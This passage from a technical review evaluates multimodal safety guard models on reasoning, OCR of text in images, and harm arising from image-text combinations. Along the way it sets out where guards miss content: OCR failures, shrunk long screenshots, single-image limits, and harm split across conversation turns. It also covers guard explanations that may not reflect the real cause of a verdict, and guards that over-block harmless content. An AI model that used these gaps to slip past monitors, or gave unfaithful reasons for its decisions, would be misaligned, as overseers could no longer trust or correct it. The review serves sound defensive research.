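The penalty lowers the model's reward only when both verdicts are correct and the output exceeds a target length. It shortened outputs by about 100 tokens per verdict. The 7-billion-parameter guard's F1 hardly changed, going from 86.1 to 86.4 on requests and from 73.1 to 72.9 on answers, so the extra tokens had contributed almost nothing.

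On video, GuardReasoner-Omni's average F1 was 81.2, compared with 69.0 for GuardReasoner-VL and 52.7 for Llama Guard 4. The two older guards classified 16 still frames from each video separately, and the researchers counted the video as flagged if any frame was. A single frame cannot show whether somebody is handing over a bag or snatching it. Three of the five video tests come from collections that GuardReasoner-Omni was trained on, but it also led GuardReasoner-VL by 6 and 12 points on the other two. On requests that include sound, it scored 86.0, against 83.6 for a general-purpose model with 30 billion parameters. The paper includes no version trained on labels alone, so these leads may come more from the video and sound data than from the reasoning.

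### Naming a risk that the policy leaves out

A policy-conditioned guard should pass content that none of its rules covers, whereas ProGuard (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) flags harmful content even if no listed category fits, and suggests a name for the missing category. It was trained on 87,000 examples split almost equally between text, images, and text with images, using a taxonomy with 11 categories and 28 subcategories.

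During training, categories were randomly removed from the list in the prompt. If the correct category was missing, the guard had to recognise that none of the others fitted and write a new name. It received half a point for recognising this and up to another half for the name, depending on how close it was in meaning to a list of synonyms for the removed category. For example, a guard shown a photograph of a dog fight and a list without "animal abuse" would receive most of the reward for answering "cruelty to animals".

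To test this, the researchers removed half the categories from each of several taxonomies. The first column of scores gives the F1 for recognising that a risk is not on the list. The second rates the suggested names from 0 to 100:

| Model | Recognising a missing category | Naming it |
|---|---|---|
| ProGuard 7B | 57–68 | 6–33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15–43 | 4–36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32–57 | 0–9 |

The two general-purpose models tended to force unsafe content into one of the remaining categories. ProGuard did this less often, but the names it gave to missing categories were often poor. On LlavaGuard's images, it scored 67 for recognising a missing category and 6 for naming it. A reviewer can use these flags to find gaps in a policy, but should not expect a usable label. An operator who has removed a category on purpose, as a wine merchant might remove the rule on alcohol, would also get flags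 for content that the service allows. Logging such items for review is safer than blocking them.

ProGuard also shows that a guard can learn to reason without a teacher's examples. Yu and colleagues trained it using only reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning, and its reasoning averaged 52 tokens. A version first fine-tuned on 2,000 examples of GPT-4o's reasoning averaged 114 tokens, and neither version was clearly more accurate across the five tasks. Much of the length of other guards' reasoning may therefore be copied from their teachers.

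### The case for a direct verdict

Even short reasoning slows a guard down. In the policy test by Song and colleagues, GuardReasoner-VL took about 20 times as long per image as a guard of the same size that gives its verdict directly. Mistral's Shieldstral, which needs only one output token, performed almost as well on unfamiliar text categories as OpenAI's much larger reasoning guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

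OpenAI acknowledges two limits of its reasoning guards, which take only text. First, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than a guard that reasons directly from a policy, and it recommends considering such a classifier for more complex risks. Second, reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to apply to all the content on a large platform.

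In one test in the same report, the guards received several policies at once and had to label each text item correctly under every one. The larger guard did so for 46.3% of items and the smaller for 43.6%. The models they were built from also reason but scored only 32.5% and 32.1%, so the gain of more than ten percentage points came from training on the task.

These findings suggest that an operator with a stable rule and 30,000 good labels should probably train a direct classifier. If the rule is new or changes every month, those labels won't exist yet, but a reasoning guard can start from the policy text alone.

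### Whether the written reason causes the verdict

A guard's written reason may not describe how it reached its verdict, though reviewers are likely to read it that way. The teacher models for GuardReasoner-VL, OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni all received the correct label before they wrote the reasoning. A guard trained on their output learns to write a plausible argument that ends in a verdict, but it could still settle on the verdict from the image and request alone.

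*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* provides the most direct evidence on whether a guard's reasoning affects its verdict. It had a guard write its reasoning for the same item again and compared the verdicts. The verdict almost never changed, and the paper concludes that the model fixes it before writing the reasoning. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because the new reasoning may repeat the same argument in different words, and the verdict would then stay the same even if it depended on the argument. A stronger test would replace the reasoning with an argument for the opposite verdict and check whether the guard's verdict changes.

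A model's final output can also be unsafe even when its written reasoning looks safe. *BEAVER* (2025), which describes a tool for checking language models, tested two general-purpose reasoning models. When their reasoning on a toxicity task ended in a decision to refuse, the tool still certified the answer as risky in 5.8% of cases for one model and 3.0% for the other. On a programming task, when the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, it certified the final answer as risky in 22% and 49% of cases. These models are not guards, and the test used only ten prompts per task.

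Some newer text guards separate reaching a verdict from explaining it. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a guard that reasons in the model's internal numbers without writing the reasoning out, and a separately trained component that explains the verdict only on request. This saves time on routine items. The paper warns that a useful explanation may not give the true cause of the verdict, and that a fluent one can make a wrong decision more convincing.

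*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) takes a similar approach. One person checked 100 of the guard's explanations and found that they generally agreed with its verdicts. This agreement doesn't show that the reasoning in the explanations led to the verdicts, because an explanation written to fit a verdict would also agree with it.

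OpenAI did not train the reasoning of its gpt-oss-safeguard models to look a particular way, because it wanted to see how they interpret a policy. OpenAI cautions that the reasoning can therefore contain invented material, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy the model received. An auditor who finds a rule quoted in the reasoning should check that the policy contains it.

*ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that, besides accuracy, developers should test whether the guard's reasoning rests on the policy and whether its verdict follows from that reasoning. An operator can run a rough version of both tests. In the hotel safe example, the guard reasoned that nothing suggested the safe belonged to somebody else. Changing the question to "How do I open my roommate's safe without the code?" should therefore change both the reason and the verdict. If only the reason changes, the operator shouldn't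 present that reason to users or auditors as the basis of the decision.

### Sending only uncertain items to the reasoning mode

OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning guard should assess. NVIDIA's switchable guard allows the same arrangement with one model, since its reasoning can be turned on or off. The page for NVIDIA's earlier text-only guard, *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, describes the mode without reasoning as very effective for standard safety categories, which leaves the reasoning mode for custom policies and difficult cases.

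A simple routing rule has four steps:

1. Run the fast mode on every request and compute a score from the probabilities of the two verdict words.
2. Pass requests that score below 0.2 and block those that score above 0.8.
3. Run the reasoning mode on the rest and use its verdict, not its score, which is likely to be close to 0 or 1 even for difficult cases.
4. If the reasoning reaches its length limit without a verdict, send the request to a human reviewer.

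Suppose a service receives a million requests with images a day, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the fast scores divide them as follows:

| Fast score | Requests | Harmful requests | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 913,000 | 500 | Pass |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 80,000 | 4,000 | Use the reasoning mode |
| Above 0.8 | 7,000 | 5,500 | Block |

If the fast mode takes 0.15 seconds and the reasoning mode 1.8 seconds, the costs are:

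| | Fast mode only | Reasoning on everything | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing time per day | 42 hours | 500 hours | 82 hours |
| Average delay | 0.15 s | 1.80 s | 0.29 s |
| Delay for uncertain requests | 0.15 s | 1.80 s | 1.95 s |

Routing takes about a sixth of the processing time of reasoning about every input. 92% of users notice no difference, while the other 8% wait almost two seconds.

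Whether that wait is worthwhile depends on how much more accurately the reasoning mode classifies the uncertain requests. Suppose the fast mode, with a threshold of 0.5, would catch 2,600 of the 4,000 harmful ones and wrongly block 15,000 of the 76,000 harmless ones. If the reasoning mode would catch 3,200 and wrongly block 9,000, the 40 extra hours of processing would stop 600 more harmful requests and prevent 6,000 wrongful blocks. Overall recall would rise from 81% to 87%.

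NVIDIA's results show that an operator can't assume such an improvement. Before adopting the rule, the operator should run both modes on perhaps 500 labelled requests from the uncertain range and count how many verdicts reasoning corrects and how many it makes wrong. If it corrects 45 and makes 20 wrong, the net gain is 25 correct verdicts, or 5% of the requests. If the counts are about equal, the reasoning mode adds delay without improving accuracy. The operator should repeat the count for each policy, since a combined figure could hide a loss like the one on film production.

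Routing misses the 500 harmful requests that scored below 0.2, because they never reach the reasoning mode. To find out what they have in common, the operator can later run the reasoning mode on a random 1% of the passed requests. Checking this sample takes under five hours of processing a day, but it would include only about five of the 500, so the operator would need several weeks to see a pattern.

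For some products, the reasoning mode can also run after the content is visible. OpenAI sometimes does this to keep delays short, and can still intervene if the guard finds something unsafe. This works for a picture on a social network, which the operator can take down a few seconds later. It works less well for instructions from a chat assistant, which the user may already have read or copied.

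## Catching harmful text inside images

A text guard can read a threat typed into a chat box, but it can't read the same threat in a photo of a handwritten note, because the photo arrives as pixels rather than characters. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, two text-only guards missed every harmful picture and let through all 200 harmless ones. An operator who checked only the harmless pictures would see no false alarms and could not tell that the guards missed the harmful ones.

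An image guard receives the pixels that make up any text in an image, but it may have learned to recognise scenes, such as nudity or injuries, and not to read. *ShieldGemma 2* lists text overlays among its guard's limitations. Words can make a harmless picture harmful, and Google treats judging the combination as outside that guard's scope. Even a slur on a plain white background is a problem for the guard, because its three default policies do not cover hate speech and Google did not fine-tune it for any others.

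An operator can close the gap by using OCR (optical character recognition) to extract text from the image and passing that text to a text guard, or by using a guard that reads text directly from the image.

### From pixels to a verdict

Suppose a student photographs a laboratory poster with the warning "Never mix bleach with ammonia" and types "What happens if I do?" An OCR pipeline handles this in five steps.

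The first step is to find the text. *Index-MSR* (2025), which describes a speech recogniser that also reads words in video frames, uses a pipeline based on the OCR system PP-OCRv5. The pipeline cleans up and straightens the image, and then a detection model marks each line of text. Detection tends to fail on pale letters against a pale background, tiny print and lettering that curves around a logo. Later steps cannot recover a missed line because they receive the same empty result as they would for a picture with no text.

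Second, it transcribes each line. Handwriting is difficult because letters vary and run together, and a recogniser trained on the Latin alphabet may return nonsense for Thai or Arabic. A single mistake can reverse the meaning. If the software drops "Never", the safety poster becomes an instruction to make poisonous gas. Word error rate, the usual quality measure, counts this as one wrong word in five. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared the word error rates of vision-language models with their accuracy on questions shown as images, and found a correlation of only 0.238. They suggest that a few key words matter more than the overall rate. An operator choosing OCR software should therefore test it on the words that decide verdicts, including "not" and "never".

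Third, it joins the fragments in reading order. Sorting them from top to bottom and left to right works for a simple page but interleaves the lines of a two-column page. In a screenshot of a chat, the joined text may also fail to show who wrote which message.

Fourth, it sends the transcript to the text guard together with the user's message, because a question like "What happens if I do?" can't be understood without the poster's text. Labelling the two parts, for example as "text in image" and "user's message", lets the guard distinguish the user's words from those in the image.

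The text in a long screenshot can exceed the guard's input limit. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt and audited a published classifier for TikTok videos. The classifier puts the speech transcript and the on-screen text into one field and keeps only the first 64 word pieces, so a long transcript can crowd out the on-screen text. It also kept a smaller share of the text from Vietnamese clips than from English ones, because the software splits Vietnamese into more pieces. The audit found no significant difference in the final verdicts between languages, but the smallest language group had only 12 harmless clips, too few to reveal one. An operator can avoid the limit by splitting long text into overlapping sections and checking each.

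Finally, the software combines the text guard's verdict with the image guard's. The image guard is still needed because the transcript leaves out everything in the picture except its words. *DefenSee* (2025) describes a defence that splits the work in a similar way, using OCR alongside two modules that pick out the main subject and other prominent parts of the image.

### How stage errors multiply

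A harmful message gets through if any stage fails. The figures below are illustrative, for 1,000 images with harmful text:

| Stage | Success rate | Images remaining |
|---|---|---|
| OCR finds the text | 90% | 900 |
| OCR transcribes it well enough | 95% | 855 |
| Text guard flags the transcript | 85% | 727 |

The chain catches 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 = 73% of the images, a lower rate than any single stage. A perfect text guard would raise this to 86%, perfect detection to 81% and perfect transcription to 77%, so in this example the operator should improve the guard first. The multiplication is valid only if each stage's rate is measured on images that passed the previous stage. A transcription rate measured on clean scans would overstate how many images the chain catches.

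Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, measured such a chain. They prompted five image generators to draw offensive words, read the pictures with OCR and passed the result to Detoxify, a classifier for toxic text. They also ran two filters built to detect unsafe scenes. The table shows the share of pictures that each method flagged:

| Image generator | OCR and Detoxify | Stable Diffusion filter | Multiheaded Detector |
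|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 91% | 46% | 16% |
| SD3 | 76% | 33% | 14% |
| Infinity | 65% | 31% | 10% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 61% | 34% | 6% |
| SDXL | 50% | 27% | 7% |

Detoxify flagged every word when it was typed, so the losses come from drawing the words and reading them back. Some losses aren't dangerous, because a generator that spells badly sometimes produces nothing legible. But Kumar and colleagues also show misspelled words that a person recognises at once and Detoxify scores as harmless. FLUX spelled most accurately of the five generators, so its result is probably the closest to what an operator could expect from clear printed text. The scene filters did far worse, so an ordinary image filter is a poor substitute for reading the text.

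An operator can find the weak stage in the same way. A person types out the text from 200 harmful images, and the text guard classifies both the typed and OCR versions. If it flags 170 of the typed versions and 145 of the OCR versions, OCR errors account for a net loss of 25, and the guard misses 30 even when the text is transcribed correctly.

### Blocking when either guard fires

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to block an image if either guard flags it, which raises recall. Suppose the image guard catches 40% of images with harmful text, the OCR chain catches 73%, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 0.60 × 0.27 ≈ 16% of these images and catch 84%.

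False alarms also add up. If the guards have false positive rates of 2% and 3%, and their errors are independent, the combined rate is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.9%

The true figure could be anywhere from 3%, if the text guard also wrongly flags every harmless image that the image guard does, to 5%, if they never wrongly flag the same one. At a rate of 4.9%, the two guards together would wrongly block about 49,000 of a million harmless images with text, compared with 20,000 for the image guard alone. The text guard adds no false alarms on images without text, so if only a third of the million contained text, the total would be about 30,000.

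Requiring both guards to flag an input would cut false alarms to 0.06%, but recall would fall to 29%. That is too low for most rules, since the two guards are meant to catch different things.

Some guards learn the "either fires" rule in training. According to *Shieldstral*, Mistral asks about the image alone, the accompanying text alone and the two together, and labels the combination unsafe if either part is unsafe. This is a sensible default for a picture and a caption, but it leaves the training data without examples of a caption that makes an alarming picture acceptable.

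### Guards that read the text themselves

A native guard replaces the chain with one model and one error rate. It also processes the words together with the rest of the image, so it can tell a newspaper headline from graffiti. It can work very well on clean printed text. GuardReasoner-VL, the native guard in Zhang and colleagues' test, caught harmful requests equally well whether they were typed or drawn. It also blocked 14 of 100 ordinary harmless requests when they were typed and 11 when they were drawn, so reading text from images did not increase false alarms.

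Text in real images comes in many fonts and sizes, which can affect how well models read it. Sun and colleagues showed seven general-purpose vision-language models the same questions in different fonts, and accuracy varied by up to 47 percentage points. A handwriting font lowered it the most. Most of the models could handle images at half size but did much worse with smaller ones. On page images from scientific papers and screenshots of Wikipedia articles, the gap between reading images and reading typed text was often much smaller. The tests covered knowledge, mathematics and reading rather than safety, so they show which conditions to include when testing a guard but not how many harmful images it would miss.

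Long screenshots are a particular weakness. Llama Guard 3 Vision's four image chunks, for example, are only 2,240 pixels tall even when stacked in a column. A screenshot 10,000 pixels tall would shrink to less than a quarter of its height, reducing 40-pixel letters to about 9 pixels. OCR software can read the original image at full size, and an operator with a native guard can get much the same benefit by cutting the screenshot into overlapping pieces. *Text2VLM* (2025) also found that open models had trouble with long passages and often understood text in pictures less well than typed text.

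Giving a native guard the OCR transcript as well as the image may not help. *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) tested adding transcripts for two strong vision-language models on 528 questions about images, and neither model scored higher on the contest's main measure. This is probably because the models could already read most of the text, while the transcripts added repeated fragments, broken symbols and lines in the wrong order. Sending the transcript to a separate text guard at least keeps those errors out of the image guard's input.

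A vision-language model can also act as the OCR software, but it should transcribe and judge in separate calls. When Sun and colleagues had InternVL3-8B transcribe school mathematics problems and then solve them in a second call, accuracy rose from 43% to 88%. On science questions, the same method lowered accuracy from 90% to 71%. Asking for the transcript and the answer in one response reduced both scores to zero.

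### OCR against native guards on the same images

Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, provide a direct comparison. Their company's product, KidsNanny, first runs an image classifier and an object detector. It then passes the OCR text and the names of the detected objects to a language model with 7 billion parameters, which never sees the picture. They compared it with two guards that take the image itself, using the sexual-content images in UnsafeBench. In 44 of these images, the verdict depended mainly on the text. The counts below follow from the published recall and precision:

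| System | Harmful images flagged, of 25 | Harmless images flagged, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny, with OCR | 25 | 8 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 21 | 14 |
| LlavaGuard | 14 | 7 |

The OCR system caught every harmful image but also flagged 42% of the harmless ones. LlavaGuard missed 11 harmful images, a large gap even in a sample this small. ShieldGemma 2's result is weak evidence of how well it can read text. Its published scores on the full set of 1,054 images imply that it flagged about 93% of the harmless images and 94% of the harmful ones, so as configured it barely distinguished between them.

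On 257 images that combined text with a picture, KidsNanny had a recall of 90% and LlavaGuard 75%, but KidsNanny flagged about a third of the harmless images and LlavaGuard about a fifth. Panchal and colleagues also report a recall of 40% for ShieldGemma 2 on these images, which would mean it missed 93 harmful ones. But it missed only about 44 in the full set from which these images came, so the two figures cannot come from the same run.

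OCR seems to be faster. KidsNanny took 0.12 seconds per image, ShieldGemma 2 took 1.1 and LlavaGuard took 4.1. But Song and colleagues measured ShieldGemma 2 at 0.13 seconds in their policy test, so much of the difference may come from hardware and settings.

The company tested its own product on only one category of harm, and the systems differ in much more than how they read text in images. A fairer experiment would train one model to classify both images and transcripts, then compare its results on the same images with and without OCR. Zhang and colleagues do not fill this gap because, as they state, their results do not cover OCR placed in front of a text guard.

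Older public tests do not help much either. MM-SafetyBench (2023), a set of 5,040 pairs of requests and images, was an early attempt to test models on harmful words drawn in pictures. *SingGuard* reports F1 scores on this set of 0.27 for LlavaGuard, 0.61 for Llama Guard 4, 0.88 for the largest SingGuard model and 0.97 for ShieldGemma 2. The makers of ShieldGemma 2 exclude text overlays, so its high score is a reason to doubt the test. The original set contains only harmful requests, so a guard that flags everything gets a perfect score.

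On this evidence, a native guard is the better starting point for a chat assistant, where the picture and the question need to be judged together. OCR with a text guard is worth adding if users post many long screenshots, or if the text guard covers languages or harms that the native guard does not. Neither approach solves the problem of memes whose meaning depends on both the picture and the words. People trying to evade the guard can also exploit every weakness described here.

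### News screenshots, quoted slurs and teaching slides

A guard that reads text in images better raises more false alarms when people report, quote or teach about offensive words, because it now detects those words. When requests were shown as images, GuardReasoner-VL blocked 81 of 100 harmless ones chosen because they look harmful, compared with 11 of the ordinary ones. It still blocked 76 of the harmful-looking requests when they were typed, so the problem is how it judges the text rather than how it reads it.

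A transcript makes that judgment harder because it leaves out the rest of the image. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which is the name of a disease in a hospital but may be a sexual insult beside a picture of certain people. Text guards also have biases, which carry over to images when the guards check text extracted by OCR. Subasi and Chudziak cite an audit which found that five commercial text moderation services wrongly flagged too much content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. A guard that checks text from images could easily make the same mistake with a screenshot in which someone documents abuse they received.

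The policy can restore some of the context if it names things that the guard can see:

A guard classifier should block text in an image that insults people for their race, religion, disability or sexuality, or threatens them. It should allow such text if the image also shows a news headline reporting it, a caption or lesson title explaining it, or a reply condemning it, or if the user's message asks how to report or respond to it.

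Four images show what information the guard needs to apply this rule:

| Image | What shows the context | Intended verdict |
|---|---|---|
| News page quoting a politician's slur | Headline | Allow |
| Slide with a 1930s propaganda slogan | Lesson title and dated caption | Allow |
| Screenshot of a threat the user received | The user's typed question about reporting it | Allow |
| The same slogan alone on a coloured background | Nothing | Block |

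A text guard can apply the exemption to the first two images only if OCR captures the headline and the lesson title as well as the offensive words. It needs the user's message for the third. If an operator sends only the suspicious line, the guard lacks the context it needs to apply the exemption.

The exemption also has to appear in both guards' policies. Under "either fires", the text guard can still block a news page that the image guard correctly allows. One solution is to treat the text guard's flag as provisional and send the picture, the transcript and the user's message to a native guard for the final verdict. In KidsNanny, the second stage can overrule the first in this way, and adding it reduced false alarms on the full image set from 133 to 123 without lowering recall. The gain is modest, and the second stage received only text and object names.

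Some rules should have no exemption for quoted text. A slur does less damage in a news report than when it is aimed at a reader, but working instructions for a weapon are just as useful when a news report quotes them. Where a rule does have an exemption, the operator needs to test it on real screenshots. SingGuard's 72% accuracy on newly permitted content suggests that even a well-written exemption may leave more than a quarter of such images blocked.

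## Catching harm that arises only from image and text together

Compositional harm lies in the combination of an image and text that are each harmless alone. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rooftop photograph with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like". The photograph could come from a property listing and the words from someone booking a parachute jump, but together they suggest that the writer may be thinking of suicide. This kind of harm is harder to catch than a threat such as a photograph of a kitchen knife captioned "You're next". A text guard has a good chance of catching that threat because the words are hostile even without the picture.

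The text can be a typed message or part of the picture, as in a meme. The guard has to read a meme's words first, but reading them correctly is not enough to determine what they mean alongside the picture.

### What two separate scores can and cannot do

An operator who already has an image guard and a text guard might add their scores and flag a pair when the total passes a threshold. This can work. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, use the example of a skunk with the caption "love the way you smell today". The insult disappears if roses replace the skunk, or if the caption becomes "skunks have a very particular smell". Suppose the skunk and the compliment each score 1, and the roses and the factual caption each score 0:

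| | Compliment (1) | Factual caption (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk (1) | 2, insult | 1, harmless |
| Roses (0) | 1, harmless | 0, harmless |

A threshold of 1.5 flags only the insult. A rule that blocks when either guard flags its input fails even in this easy case. To catch the insult, one of the guards would have to flag the skunk or the compliment by itself, and it would then also flag a harmless pair.

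Addition fails when two harmful pairs both become harmless on exchanging their texts. Suppose one post shows a bottle of bleach with the words "Give your child this every morning", and another shows a child's prescribed asthma inhaler with "Never let your child have this". Both posts give dangerous advice. If they exchange texts, both give sound advice. Let a be the image guard's score, b the text guard's score and t the threshold. Four correct verdicts require:

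a(bleach) + b(give) > t

a(inhaler) + b(never) > t

a(bleach) + b(never) ≤ t

a(inhaler) + b(give) ≤ t

Adding the first two lines shows that the four scores sum to more than 2t, but adding the last two shows that the same scores sum to 2t or less. This is a contradiction, so at least one verdict must be wrong whatever the scores and threshold. Better guards or different weights would not help, because the argument holds for any set of scores, including weighted ones. The verdict has to come from something that processes the image and the text together.

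A vision-language model processes image and text together, but a good test result does not prove that it needed to combine them. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) paired safe and hazardous scenes with requests either to describe the scene or to act on it. Asking how to serve a dish, for example, is harmful only if the food in the picture is spoiled. Each group of four pairs contained one unsafe pair, the request to act on the hazardous scene. Linear classifiers trained on the internal representations of Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2 ranked the unsafe pair first in 95.8% and 93.0% of groups, respectively. A classifier using only the image or only the text could do so in at most 50%.

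The classifiers still reached 93.0% and 85.9% when the models encoded the image and the text separately. A linear classifier on two separate encodings adds an image score to a text score, so it can solve these groups for the same reason that addition works on the skunk example. Groups like the bleach and the inhaler would be a stricter test.

### Hateful Memes, the first large test

Kiela and colleagues, at Facebook, built a set of 10,000 memes in which neither the picture nor the caption alone should be enough to identify hate. They first removed real memes that contained slurs, because those can be judged from the words alone. Annotators rebuilt the remaining memes on licensed stock photographs, and others rated whether the results were hateful. For each hateful meme, annotators then looked for the smallest change to the picture or caption that would make it harmless.

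In the test set, 40% of the memes were hateful only when the image and text were combined, and 10% were hateful because of the image or the text alone. Another 40% were harmless versions of hateful memes, half with a changed image and half with a changed caption. The remaining 10% were unrelated harmless memes.

| Who or what judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained annotators | 84.7% |
| Best model, using picture and caption together | 69.5% |
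| Average of separate picture and caption scores | 63.2% |
| Caption only | 62.8% |
| Picture only (better of two) | 52.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Averaging the image and caption scores did barely better than using the caption score alone. Adding the scores can in principle separate a hateful meme from its two counterparts, so the poor result is probably because the models of 2020 were poor at detecting what a picture or phrase implies.

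The memes have been public since 2020 and may be in the training data of newer models, so a high score on them today would be weak evidence that a model has caught up with people. A newer test, built from images outside the earlier datasets, gives a better idea of the remaining gap between models and people.

### VLSU: separate labels for each half and for the pair

VLSU, from Apple, has 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written requests, covering 15 harm categories. Each pair has separate labels for the image, the text and the combination, and each label can be safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content refers to a harmful subject without promoting it, as a history lesson might. Of the 27 possible sets of three labels, 17 occur in the data.

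In the version published in 2026, Palaskar and colleagues tested 17 general-purpose models. The models they compared in detail were right about 90% of the time when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but only about 20% to 55% of the time when the image and the text were each safe and the combination was unsafe. In 34% of the mistakes on combinations, the model had judged both the image and the text correctly when it saw them alone, so improving how it reads images or text would not have been enough.

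The 20–55% range is less precise than it looks, for two reasons. The models had to choose among three labels, so calling an unsafe pair "borderline" counted as a mistake, although a cautious operator might block it anyway. The paper also lists only 126 comparisons between annotators for this group, which suggests about 40 pairs. With that few pairs, an accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of about 15 points. Even so, the drop from 90% is too large to be due to chance.

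GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tied for the best F1, 74.6, on the simpler task of judging whether a pair is unsafe, while people scored 91. These models date from 2025, so the best current models may do better.

### How guards themselves perform

VLSU's results come from general-purpose models that the researchers asked to act as classifiers. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight dedicated guards alongside seven general-purpose models. One of its sources is SIUO, a set of 167 image-text pairs whose halves are safe separately but unsafe together. Average recall on SIUO was 39%. The table also gives false positive rates, which come from two other sets because SIUO has no harmless pairs. One set contains ordinary questions about pictures. The other combines harmless pictures with wording copied from known attacks, such as a request for steps to perform the activity shown.

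| Guard or model | Recall on SIUO | False positives, ordinary questions | False positives, suspicious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 73% | 21% | 74% |
| MultiGuard | 51% | 0% | 84% |
| OmniGuard 7B | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 1% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 37% | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B, fine-tuned as a guard | 49% | 0% | 47% |

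OmniGuard rarely raises a false alarm but misses nearly all compositional harm. GuardReasoner-Omni catches far more of it but also flags about a fifth of ordinary questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, has almost the same recall as GuardReasoner-Omni with many fewer false alarms. An operator who expects a lot of compositional harm should therefore include a general-purpose model in the trial, even if it costs more to run.

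Wang and colleagues also replaced the pictures with blank ones. MultiGuard still flagged 79% of these inputs, while GuardReasoner-Omni flagged none. MultiGuard's score of 51% on SIUO is therefore poor evidence that it connects pictures with words. An operator can easily repeat this check with any guard.

### Why guards miss these pairs

Many guards train on image-text pairs that can be labeled from the image or the text alone. Mistral's training rule for Shieldstral, for instance, labels a pair unsafe if either part is unsafe, and GuardReasoner-VL's joined examples follow the same rule. This teaches a guard to look for one unsafe part. Balancing the number of examples does not necessarily help. Yu and colleagues balanced ProGuard's training data because existing guards had learned mostly from text. But the dataset they used for harmful pairs contained only unsafe requests, so they took harmless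 pairs from a general collection of captioned images. A guard could learn to label these pairs by recognizing which source they came from, without connecting any image with its text.

Public tests have the same weakness, so developers may not notice the problem. Zhang and colleagues audited five of them and found a shortcut in each. In VLGuard, a classifier that used only coarse colour statistics ranked a random unsafe item above a random safe one 98.9% of the time. When the researchers paired harmful and harmless requests about the same photograph, a classifier that saw a blank grey picture in place of the photograph ranked them correctly 96.5% of the time, because the wording was enough to tell them apart.

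Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found an even simpler shortcut in the chat part of MSSBench, a test of requests whose safety depends on the scene. Calling every picture with a side longer than 640 pixels "unsafe" was right 82.3% of the time. That rule tied or beat six of seven commercial models; the exception was Claude Opus 5.5, at 88.4%. On a corrected subset of only 88 pairs of scenes, where image size no longer helps, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%, so at least one recent model does not depend on that shortcut.

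Another cause is labelling the image alone. If every picture of a rooftop is labelled "safe", a guard trained on those labels doesn't learn which accompanying text would make the picture worrying. LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 judge images this way and take no user request. SafeAtlas-VL labels the image, the request and the answer separately, so a harmless picture can at least be paired with a request labelled harmful.

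Some guards accept only one image and one message, so they can also miss harm that depends on other images or earlier messages. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a test with 2,185 items, each with two images and a neutral question. A picture of a camera and a picture of a bedroom, for example, can together imply secret filming. Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts only one image, so it would receive either the camera or the bedroom. Harm can also be spread across a conversation. A user might upload a photograph of a house, talk about an ex-partner who lives there, and ask three messages later when the street is quietest. A guard that receives only the photograph and the last message lacks the context that makes the question suspicious. SingGuard accepts several images and the earlier dialogue, but the operator still has to send them.

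### Harmless pairs with one alarming half

Guards and general-purpose models also make the opposite mistake. In VLSU, models often labeled a safe or borderline combination unsafe if either half was unsafe. If a user sends a photograph of a historical atrocity and asks "What time period did this occur in?", the question needs a factual answer, but a guard that checks only the photograph would block the request.

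Tests with only harmful pairs give high scores to models that flag too much. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) is one such test, with 400 pairs that are unsafe only in combination. GLM-4.1V, a reasoning model, got 99.5% of them right, the highest score among the models that Palaskar and colleagues compared. On VLSU, where about two-thirds of the pairs are safe or borderline, its accuracy was the lowest, at 40.8%. Its F1 there was 51.9, only slightly above the 49 that flagging every pair would have scored. Its near-perfect result on MSTS therefore probably came from flagging almost everything.

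Adding the picture to the text can reduce false alarms. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a safety judge for robots on matching safe and unsafe scenes. With text alone, the judge caught most of the unsafe cases but also flagged some safe ones. Adding the picture lowered the share of safe cases flagged from 30% to 15% with a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 25% to 14% with a 32-billion-parameter model.

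Telling a model to be more lenient is a poor fix. When Palaskar and colleagues changed Gemini 1.5's instructions to stress helpfulness instead of harmlessness, its refusal rate fell from 62.4% to 10.4% on borderline requests, but also from 90.8% to 53.9% on unsafe ones.

### Remedies with measured results

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to assess the image, then the text and its intent, and then the two together. Palaskar and colleagues found that this raised F1 on VLSU from 45.8 to 54.4 for GPT-4o and from 42.3 to 51.4 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Scores for three stronger models changed by about one point or less, so the instruction is likely to help mainly with weak models. The best score was still 65.3, far below the human score of 91.

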